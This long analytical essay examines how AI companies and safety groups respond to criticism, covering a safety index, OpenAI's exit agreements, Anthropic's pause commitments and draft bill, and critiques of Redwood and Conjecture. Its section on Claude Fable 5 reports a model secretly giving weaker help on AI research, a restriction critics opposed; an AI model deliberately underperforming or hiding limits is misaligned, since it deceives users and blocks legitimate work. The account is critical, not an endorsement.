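The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade what companies do as well as what they publish. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. According to its two-page summary, the index is meant to create "reputational pressure" on companies that might otherwise be tempted by profit to neglect safety.

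For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk testing, harms that have already happened, and protection for whistleblowers. They used public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew best. Five are professors of computer science or related subjects, one directs an AI governance program at Oxford, and one founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas.

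The experts could weight each indicator as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't reconstruct why a company got a C, though they can check why it lost a point on the transparency index. But the experts can deny credit for a well-written policy that a company ignores, which would earn credit under a yes-or-no test of whether the policy exists.

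The first edition, in November 2024, covered six companies. The second, in July 2025, covered seven, and its main news was the title of its press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). The third followed in December 2025 and the fourth in July 2026. The fourth was still the latest on the Future of Life Institute's home page in early December 2026. The table gives overall grades from the last two editions, the scores behind the newer grades, and the results in two of the six areas. "Existential safety" means a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

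| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Information sharing, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B− | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
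| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D− | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, one company's grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. OpenAI's fall means very little, because a C+ starts at 2.3, OpenAI scored 2.28, and the report's text still describes this as a C+. The July edition also had a slightly different panel and two new indicators, on safety incidents and on military use. These changes could have lowered some grades even if the companies' practices had not changed.

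xAI's fall has clearer reasons. It failed the section on current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children. It also didn't answer the survey, which it had done before.

Meta rose in the index after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but the index may not have caused that change. The institute itself notes that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The same doubt applies to Google DeepMind, which the institute praised for adding manipulation to the risks in its framework. Wan and colleagues had noticed this addition months earlier and pointed out that it matched a risk named in the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, which Google had signed.

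Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that there had been almost no interest at first, and that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. "It shows that they care," he said. The companies may instead have wanted better grades, since one of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the survey, and answering also lets a company present its practices in a good light. In the same period, companies were dropping out of the transparency index, which requires a report on 100 indicators, so their greater willingness to answer questions seems limited to this survey.

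The most serious finding of the July edition was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic kept its C+ and still had the best grade for its safety framework, a B−. Google DeepMind's overall grade didn't change either, and Meta's went up. The grades covered much more than this commitment, and they might have been higher if the companies had kept it. But a company could take back one of its most demanding commitments without a visible change in its grade. All four companies backed away from theirs while the institute was grading them about twice a year, so whatever pressure the index created didn't prevent this.

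### Objections from Mistral and about the panel

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies like itself that release their models openly. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the businesses that use it decide which safety controls to add. Mistral also argued that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

The objection is partly right. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company has little control over this once people have downloaded the model. But a company that releases its models openly can still publish a safety framework, set up a whistleblower policy or answer a survey, and Mistral had done none of these. Mistral also did badly on the 2025 transparency index, where companies with open models scored higher on average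 than those with closed ones. It scored 18, for a model it had not released openly, and got no points for disclosing what went into that model.

Axios raised the other objection, that the panel shares the institute's outlook. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, spoke of flashing red lights and fire alarms in a warning about AI to a United Nations conference around the time the index came out. The choice of indicators also reflects an outlook. One gives credit to companies that endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could run careful tests, treat its whistleblowers well and still disagree with that statement.

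The order of the nine companies hardly changes if you drop existential safety, where the panel's worries should count most, and average the letter grades for the other five areas. Only Z.ai and Alibaba, which were 0.01 apart, swap places. The transparency researchers, a separate team asking different questions, also put Anthropic first among the eight companies that appear in both indexes, followed by Google and OpenAI. The ranking therefore deserves more trust than the letter grades. A panel with other views would probably have produced a similar ranking, but it might well have given higher grades, because the same evidence can earn a C+ or a B depending on how dangerous the grader thinks the technology is.

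Agreement between the two indexes is weaker support than it seems, however, because both depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The same companies might score well on both simply because they publish the most.

### What companies get credit for

When a measure becomes a target, people find ways to raise the number without improving what it measures. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Whether it is a problem for a scorecard of AI companies depends on what the scorecard is for.

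A transparency index grades companies on what they disclose, so writing answers to please the graders can still do some good. IBM's 2025 report followed the format of the researchers' sample answers almost line by line, but it also included facts that companies usually keep private, such as an estimate that one model had cost $10 million to build. IBM was also the only company that gave outsiders such as auditors access to its training data. The risk is that companies earn points for uninformative answers like "text generation". The researchers can tighten the questions, as they did in 2025, but each change makes scores harder to compare across years.

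Companies mostly publish information that has little downside for them. All 13 companies in the 2025 edition had published their terms of use and a log of changes to their models, which they would have wanted to do even without an index. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to promote its model. Disclosing the overlap would help outsiders judge whether the test results mean anything, but it could embarrass the company. Only four companies published the results of risk tests when they released their models.

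An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models from theft found that 11 had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index. This is useful progress, although a good description doesn't show that a company's security is good.

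That gap between what companies say and what they do is a much bigger problem for a safety index. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it struggles to tell a company with bad practices from one that merely discloses little about its practices. The effect shows in the grades, where all nine companies did better on information sharing than on existential safety.

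The transparency index gives a company a point for disclosing that it has a policy to protect whistleblowers. The experts on the safety panel also judged what happened to people who spoke up. They found Meta's policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticizing it. Experts can only judge such conduct once it has come to light, usually because a journalist or former employee revealed it.

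Companies that answer honestly can also draw criticism they would have avoided by saying nothing. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its outside safety tests took place relative to its own staff's use of a new model. It said the tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The panel criticized this, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks earlier. Other companies may do the same or worse, but they gave the reviewers nothing so specific to criticize. If candid answers regularly lead to criticism, companies will learn to answer vaguely.

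The institute's web page for the index lists ways each company could raise its future score "with relatively modest effort". Some items fit that description, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, but the first items for Anthropic and OpenAI are harder. Anthropic's is to restore its commitment to pause, and OpenAI's is to take away its leaders' power to overrule their safety advisers. Either change could one day mean holding back a profitable model while competitors release theirs. So far the companies have mostly published more documents and answered more questions, and they have moved away from commitments to pause.

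## AI companies that reversed, adjusted or kept a criticized practice

A yearly grade reflects dozens of decisions, so it shows little about what any single complaint achieved. The path from complaint to response is easier to follow in five disputes between 2024 and 2026. Two concern OpenAI, two concern Anthropic, and the fifth concerns several companies, mainly Anthropic, backing away from promises to pause.

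### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison copied onto his blog. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

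The agreement was a serious fault because it silenced the people who knew most about OpenAI's safety work. It was also hard to discover because everyone who signed had promised to keep it secret. It became public after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in the company's leaders, left without signing.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologized the next day, writing that he "did not know this was happening" and "should have". Four days later Piper published leaked documents. Gizmodo reported that they showed the signatures of Altman and other senior executives on papers that gave the company this power over former staff. The documents also showed that the company had rushed people to sign, giving one departing employee seven days although the original contract allowed 60. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), which reprints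 part of Piper's second report, calls the threat to equity severe and fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley.

OpenAI backed down on May 23, six days after the first report. It wrote to former employees that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and never would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also said it would remove the ban on criticism from its exit paperwork and release people who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also stops the company from criticizing the employee, and probably only a few senior people had one.

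It was hard to check whether OpenAI had released everyone else. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't say so, so outsiders couldn't distinguish them from released employees who had nothing to add. Critics worried most about at least 12 former employees who worked on AI policy and six who worked on safety evaluations, because people in those jobs may need to say unwelcome things about OpenAI.

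Piper later said she was confident that the release was wide. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the letter told her afterwards that they had been released, and many others confirmed that they had too. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the letter, apart from people with mutual clauses. Some who had signed earlier had to ask OpenAI to release them, and it did. This is fairly good evidence, since OpenAI would have gained little by secretly keeping a few people bound and would have risked a second scandal.

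Two other doubts concerned how free the released people were. First, some critics questioned whether the letter would hold up if the company changed its mind, because it was not a new contract. Second, OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock market, so former staff could usually sell them only in sales that the company organized, and the letter did not promise that those who criticized the company could take part.

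OpenAI said it had noticed the problem with its exit agreements in February and begun to fix it in April, before any of this was public. Yet its chief operating officer signed exit papers with the old terms as late as April 29. When employees objected in private, the company stopped threatening to cancel their equity and instead threatened to shut them out of share sales. It released them within a week once the agreements became public. Publicity was not the only pressure, because the two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team had resigned that same week and current employees were complaining about the agreements, so the company had reason to fear losing more people.

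OpenAI reached the fifth rung of the ladder, a changed practice, when it dropped the clause. The change has probably lasted long enough to reach the sixth rung too, though the evidence is limited. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 criticized the company openly, but they may have been free to do so because they refused to sign anything.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden limit

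In the second case, Anthropic disclosed the fault itself. It released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card. In one paragraph of the card, Anthropic explained that the model would give deliberately weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users would get an answer with no sign that it had been weakened.

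Fable 5 also had limits on cybersecurity and biology, but users saw a notice when a less powerful model took over in those areas, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Criticism began within hours. Anthropic's own document had disclosed the limit, so critics didn't have to prove it existed. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best tools for his work "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that talk of safety is hype to justify monopoly. In The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect complained that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody but itself to do AI research.

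The secrecy also meant that researchers whose experiments failed couldn't tell whether the idea was bad or the model had quietly given poor advice. Even if it is rare, this is a serious defect in a tool used for science, because nobody knows which results to doubt.

Other critics objected to the limit itself, which an on-screen notice would not address. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while weakening it for others who tried to do the same. The most advanced AI would then keep advancing, he said, and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought that concentrating these abilities would slow science.

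Anthropic defended the limit as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to violate its terms. It explained the secrecy in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a safeguard they can see, for example by rewording a request until the notice disappears. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly. A hidden one can also target requests more narrowly and block fewer innocent ones.

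Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, starting that week, and that users would see a notice every time. Developers who connect to the model through their own software would get a reason for each refusal.

The limit on AI development remained. Willison was glad that Anthropic had dropped the secrecy but thought it would be much better to drop the whole category of refusals. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the safeguards, so the change may have blocked some harmless requests that the hidden version would have let through. The change still looks like an improvement, because a researcher who sees a refusal can use another tool instead of unknowingly building on a bad answer.

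Criticism almost certainly caused this change. Anthropic had chosen secrecy, defended it, and reversed itself as the complaints spread, without citing any new technical finding. It probably conceded more quickly because it already had a visible system for cybersecurity and biology that it could copy, and because it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release, when a reputation for deceiving customers would have been especially damaging.

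Another complaint about the same model did not get the same result. Anthropic stored users' prompts and the model's answers to run its new safety filters, keeping them for up to 30 days, or up to two years if a filter flagged a violation. The Decoder reported that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of this, and the dispute was still open when Anthropic dropped the secrecy. Microsoft is a much bigger customer than any of the researchers who complained about the hidden limit, but the filters depended on the stored data, so the storage was harder to give up than the secrecy.

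Showing the notices counts as a changed practice, the fifth rung, if Anthropic did what it announced, but the change is too recent to count as a lasting one. Outsiders can see the notices, but they can't easily confirm that no hidden limits remain. They knew about this limit only because Anthropic had written it down, and a company that wanted to avoid such a dispute could leave that paragraph out.

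### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an internal AI model reported solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error, such as a plus in place of a minus, invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

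OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each of the three withdrawn papers. Retraction Watch reported that it also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. In total, OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 papers, or about 2.4%. The collection's full error count can't be inferred from that share, because nobody could have read all the papers in a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that one error had spoiled three papers and expected people to find more.

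It is unclear whether an outside mathematician reported the sign error or OpenAI's own staff or software caught it. A company spokesperson welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and said OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair, which is consistent with either explanation. If OpenAI found the error itself, the withdrawal was an ordinary correction and is not evidence about public criticism.

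Mathematicians also objected more generally to publishing hundreds of papers at once and leaving others to check them. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese financial news site, collected several reactions. A volunteer group of professional mathematicians called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, shared the statement. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University found the results amazing overall, but said that someone would have to check tens of thousands of pages carefully and that the process no longer included peer review.

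Dana Moshkovitz, who studies the unique games conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, read the manuscript in her area. She found baffling constructions, vaguely explained steps and puzzling citations. Such faults make a proof much harder for a person to check, even if they don't make it wrong. OpenAI had reduced this problem by publishing some of the collection's proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

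OpenAI had faced smaller versions of this dispute before. In October 2025, one of its managers, Kevin Weil, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten supposedly open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that people had already published. The Decoder reported that Weil's post disappeared after criticism from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and others. Scientific American reported that in 2026 mathematicians examined another OpenAI result and found it less original than it had first seemed, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

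OpenAI's corrections have improved since 2025, when a post was deleted. In 2026 each withdrawn paper carried a notice explaining what had gone wrong. But OpenAI still announced results before outsiders examined them. The spokesperson's statement on the complaint about bulk release reaches only the second rung, a reply. The three withdrawals fixed particular papers but did not change how OpenAI publishes its mathematics.

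### Anthropic's draft AI bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

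Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test the companies and their most advanced models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

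Safety advocates were furious and based their criticism on the draft's text. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argued that it might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Under the draft's thresholds, the government would have no grounds to act on a danger that was serious but a year away, or that came from a cause not on the list. He also feared that passing a weak law now would use up Congress's interest and prevent a stronger one later.

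The complaint was particularly awkward for Anthropic because, as Gold (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, people had long seen it as the company that promoted safety. Hashim pointed out that Anthropic had justified building advanced AI partly by saying this would give it a voice in Washington that it could use to push for adequate rules.

Anthropic responded within four days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill. He wrote that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because some of the company's ideas were too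 new to put into legal language.

This didn't satisfy the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he accepted that nobody circulates an ideal bill, but because a draft sets the starting point for negotiation, he took this one as a sign of what Anthropic would settle for. He thought Cimino was offering to fix details without acknowledging what was wrong with the draft as a whole.

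On December 7, more than seven weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the draft himself, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that there had been mistakes in the process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. This was a bigger admission than Cimino's, but it concerned how the draft was produced. In October a spokesperson had called its contents "sensible policies" that Congress should act on.

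No revised draft seems to have been published by early December, so the case is on the third rung, a promise. The critics may have had less influence on that promise than it appears. Bills go through many drafts, and congressional staff would probably have questioned an imprecise clause on state laws anyway. Publicity explains the speed and apologetic tone of the response better than it explains the decision to edit the clause.

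### Commitments to pause

In the fifth case, critics objected to companies changing their own rules. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of danger and the protections each level required. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its protections, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". This applied whatever its competitors did, except in extreme emergencies.

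The third version, from February 2026, removed the general promise to stop even if other companies did not. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and some of the most demanding protections are now only in the industry list. Anthropic still says it would delay development in some circumstances, but these depend on its lead over competitors as well as on the danger. In exchange, Anthropic promises regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals, which it can miss without having to stop.

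Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said its tests often couldn't establish clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which makes a rule to stop at that threshold difficult to follow.

The argument about competition has some merit, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and falling behind competitors is the most obvious harm. Dropping the promise for that reason suggests that it would not have held in the situation it was written for. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, worried separately that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever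 setting off an alarm.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has weakened its safety commitments. Since April 2025, its framework has let it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The AI Safety Index found that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened theirs.

Anthropic explained its decision when it announced it, so the case is on the second rung, a reply. Critics had excellent evidence, because anyone could compare the old and new policies, and Anthropic cared about its reputation for safety, but it did not restore the promise.

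### Comparing the five

These five selected cases can't show how often criticism works, because ignored complaints rarely get this much coverage. They also come mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which may respond to criticism more than companies with worse safety grades do. The cases are more useful for comparing which parts of a complaint a company concedes and which it resists.

| Case | First response | What the company conceded | What it kept | Rung |
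|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | 1 day | Ended the ban on criticism and released most former staff | Mutual clauses | 5, probably 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Within 2 days | Told users when the limit applied | The limit | 5 |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | 1 day | Withdrew 3 papers and revised 14 | Publishing in bulk before outside review | 2 |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Within 4 days | Promised to reword a clause | Narrow grounds for blocking a model | 3 |
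| Commitments to pause | Same day | Nothing | The weaker policy | 2 |

These differences are not explained by how easily outsiders could check the fault. All five complaints were based on documents, and both versions of Anthropic's safety framework were public, while critics needed a leak to prove what was in the exit agreements. Good evidence probably helped critics get a quick answer, since no company denied the facts for long, but the companies answered quickly even when they changed almost nothing.

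A better explanation is how much each change required the company to give up. Anthropic could easily add a notice to Fable 5, but removing the limit would have meant giving up what it saw as protection against reckless competitors. OpenAI could withdraw three papers in a day, but having outsiders check all 722 first would have delayed the whole release. Rewording a clause is easy, whereas accepting a law that makes it simpler to block models could one day mean losing a product for Anthropic. In each case, the same company faced the same critics at the same time and conceded only the part that required it to give up less. This comparison is more informative than one between different companies, which vary in many other ways.

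The exit agreements are less of an exception than they seem, because the ban on criticism was valuable to OpenAI largely because it was secret. Once the public knew about the threat to take former employees' shares, OpenAI could hardly have carried it out without causing another scandal, so the threat was much less useful by the time the company gave it up. Publicity can reduce what a company loses by ending a practice that only works in secret. It did this to some extent for Fable 5's hidden limit, since researchers who knew about the limit could stop trusting the model's answers. Publicity doesn't make a promise to pause any easier to keep.

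The critics' leverage also mattered, and OpenAI's staff had the most. They could leave for a competitor, and the agreements affected their own money. The researchers who objected to Fable 5 could take their work to other models. Mathematicians could refuse to work with OpenAI, but its model had produced the manuscripts without help from most of them. The safety advocates who wanted a stronger bill or a firm promise to pause could make no comparable threat, and they were asking Anthropic to accept limits that its competitors might not share.

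Companies may have kept the practices that were more expensive to give up because of the cost, but they may also have had better arguments for them. Hardly anyone defended secretly weakening answers once it was public, but reasonable people disagree about whether a company should stop alone while others continue. The cases can't fully separate these explanations, because the companies also had the most to say in reply to the demands that would have cost them the most.

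## Criticism of safety organizations and what followed

Safety organizations have less to sell than AI companies do, which might make it easier for them to give up a criticized practice. But their field is much smaller, and critics may depend on the same funder as the organization they criticize and even share an office with it.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, is an example of how closely connected safety organizations and their funders can be. By early 2023 it had 10 researchers and had received about $21 million, almost all of it from Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's four-person board, and another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. Open Philanthropy also paid Redwood for space in Constellation, an office that Redwood ran and several other safety groups used. Anyone in the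 field who wanted to criticize Redwood had to consider how doing so might affect their own chances of getting a grant from Open Philanthropy.

Most of the debate takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Readers vote on posts, and the people under criticism often answer in the comments within hours or days. Authors can edit their posts, so readers' comments sometimes lead to corrections in the critique as well as changes at the organization. Newspapers rarely cover these disputes, so the organizations avoid most of the pressure that makes a boycotted company change.

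### Omega's critiques of Redwood and Conjecture

In March 2023 a small anonymous group calling itself Omega began a series about safety labs with large budgets. The series covered Redwood first and then, in June, Conjecture, a London startup that had raised about $10 million, mainly from venture capitalists. Omega sent each organization a draft before publishing.

Omega's main complaint about Redwood was that the lab had produced too little for its funding. Redwood received about 3.5 times as much money a year as CHAI, a safety research center at UC Berkeley, and Omega did not think Redwood's research was 3.5 times better. Omega blamed a shortage of experienced machine learning researchers, which it thought had contributed to at least two disruptive changes of direction, each followed by layoffs. It also complained that Redwood published little where other machine learning researchers would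 read it, with only two papers accepted at conferences.

The other charges concerned how Redwood treated people. Omega had heard of staff losing their jobs after a personal setback made them temporarily less productive, of trial periods as long as four months, and of frequent burnout. About ten people had described pressure to conform at Constellation.

Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that he shared many of these concerns, though he disagreed with parts of the post. He blamed the low output largely on the organization's structure and weak management practices. The reply was unusually frank, but Thomas had adapted it from notes he had been writing for months, so he probably learned little from Omega's post. One reader was surprised that he had not addressed the criticisms about senior staff, publishing and conflicts of interest, even though he had seen a draft of the post.

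The most productive argument was about Redwood's first big project, an attempt to build a language model that would never write a passage in which someone gets hurt. Redwood used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make a model fail and then training the model on them. The project fell well short. Omega called this wholly unsurprising, since hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing at similar problems, mostly with images.

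Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, answered that you can tell this story about any ambitious project that fails. People had also told him that some of his most successful projects would predictably fail. Another researcher pointed out that earlier work on text was a better comparison than work on images. Omega then clarified that it objected only to how little background research Redwood had done, not to the choice of problem, and it rewrote the passage.

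The charges about culture were harder to improve in this way. Omega removed a complaint about unwelcome flirting because the incident had not happened at Constellation. It rewrote a line about pressure to "act a certain way" after a reader objected that every workplace has some such pressure. A woman from a safety group that used the office wrote that she felt very comfortable there, but added that she is sometimes oblivious to things that bother other people. Someone else learned from an automated email that Redwood had ended their contract early, but attributed this to poor communication after talking to one of Redwood's leaders. All of these accounts could be true whether or not Redwood was a bad place to work.

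Redwood was changing who managed its researchers and had begun to give people two months' notice or feedback instead of dismissing them abruptly. But Omega reported these changes in the original post, so they began before the criticism was public. Complaints from staff, or possibly the draft of the post, may have prompted them. There seems to be no public evidence of what effect publication had.

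Steinhardt also complained in the discussion that Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, had not funded some academics he thought were obvious choices. One of its grantmakers replied that they should have contacted at least a few of these people sooner and planned to talk to several in the next quarter. Steinhardt had sent the names privately months before, so the grantmaker didn't get the idea from the public complaint, though it may have prompted them to act sooner.

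Omega was much harsher about Conjecture. It judged that all of the company's research combined would not make an acceptable workshop paper, which has to meet a lower standard than a conference paper. Omega also thought that Conjecture had grown from four people to at least 22 without finding a promising direction, and that it had no clear plan for when its investors' interest in profit conflicted with safety. Omega advised people to choose most other safety organizations over Conjecture as a place to work, and advised funders to hold off on funding the company until it had dealt with the main concerns.

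Omega also questioned whether Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was trustworthy. Part of this charge was documented. As an undergraduate in 2019, Leahy claimed to have replicated GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, but his version was much weaker, and he later explained his mistakes in public. The more serious allegation was that he and Conjecture had misrepresented themselves to funders and government officials. That allegation came from people Omega would not name, and readers could not check it.

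Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. It said it could not respond properly to accusations whose details Omega had hidden. It agreed that its research output had been weak, which it had already said publicly. It also suspected that some of the hostility came from a disagreement over strategy, because it had criticized people in the safety movement for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic.

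Omega toned down its language, made Leahy's admission of his mistakes clearer, and removed two details after Conjecture complained that it had drawn on a confidential discussion with funders. It also made its advice about jobs more precise after readers objected. One reader who had called the advice unjustified objected only to its wording by the end of the argument.

No change at Conjecture can be traced to Omega's criticism. The company had dropped its first research agenda in November 2022, seven months earlier. Its hiring had already slowed, apparently because it couldn't raise enough money. The big funders of safety work had mostly turned it down already, so further rejections wouldn't show whether Omega had any influence.

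Besides changing the two labs, Omega wanted to help newcomers, who rarely hear the criticism that insiders exchange in private. If this succeeded, some people decided not to apply for jobs, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

### The dispute over anonymity

Omega's members said they were giving up credit for the work to protect themselves from retaliation. This fear was reasonable because the field had so few funders and employers. One person objected to the series from a newly created anonymous account, and a reader remarked that this supported Omega's decision to stay anonymous. The objector replied that they had nothing against anonymity itself but wanted someone to check the critics for bad faith.

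The strongest reason for such a check is that anonymity hides conflicts of interest. Omega told readers not to assume that its members had nothing to gain, personally or professionally. It had recommended other employers, including Redwood and the safety teams at three AI companies, over Conjecture. A job seeker would want to know if an Omega member worked for one of them. Conjecture suspected either that someone had leaked its confidential discussion with funders to Omega or that an Omega member had taken part in it. Omega denied that most of the post came from that discussion but did not say whether a member had been there.

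Anonymous critics also can't stake their reputations on a claim. Omega had heard that Conjecture was damaging goodwill among policymakers. One reader pointed out that Omega, its sources and the policymakers were all anonymous, which left readers no way to judge the claim. A well-known researcher who made the same accusation would at least have risked their reputation if it was wrong.

Omega suggested that readers ask people they trust. This works for someone who already knows the field, but the series was meant for people who don't. The objector proposed a better solution, a small panel of trusted people from different organizations who would learn the critics' identities and check their funding and biases. The panel could tell readers about a conflict of interest without naming anyone. It would have to include people with no ties to the main funders, and such people may be hard to find.

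Anonymity matters much less when readers can check a claim. Anyone could count Redwood's conference papers without knowing who Omega was. Using a pseudonym also did little to hinder the most effective critic in these three cases.

### The timeline model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Scott Alexander. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. The story came with a model of when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder," an AI that can do any programming task their best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

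That June, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal (2025), examined the model's roughly 300 lines of code. Its main technical objection was to how the model projected AI's time horizon, a measure developed by the evaluation group METR. An AI with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour.

The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes, which would take 4.5 months to double. In a little under half of the simulations, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before. If T is the length of the first doubling and a is the share by which each doubling shortens, then

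months needed for n doublings = T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

With T at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, the horizon grows like this:

| Doublings | Months since the start | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 18.4 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | About 130 years of work |
| No limit | 45 | Infinite |

As n grows, (1 − a)^n approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings take only T/a = 45 months. If every doubling took 4.5 months instead, the horizon after 45 months would be 256 hours.

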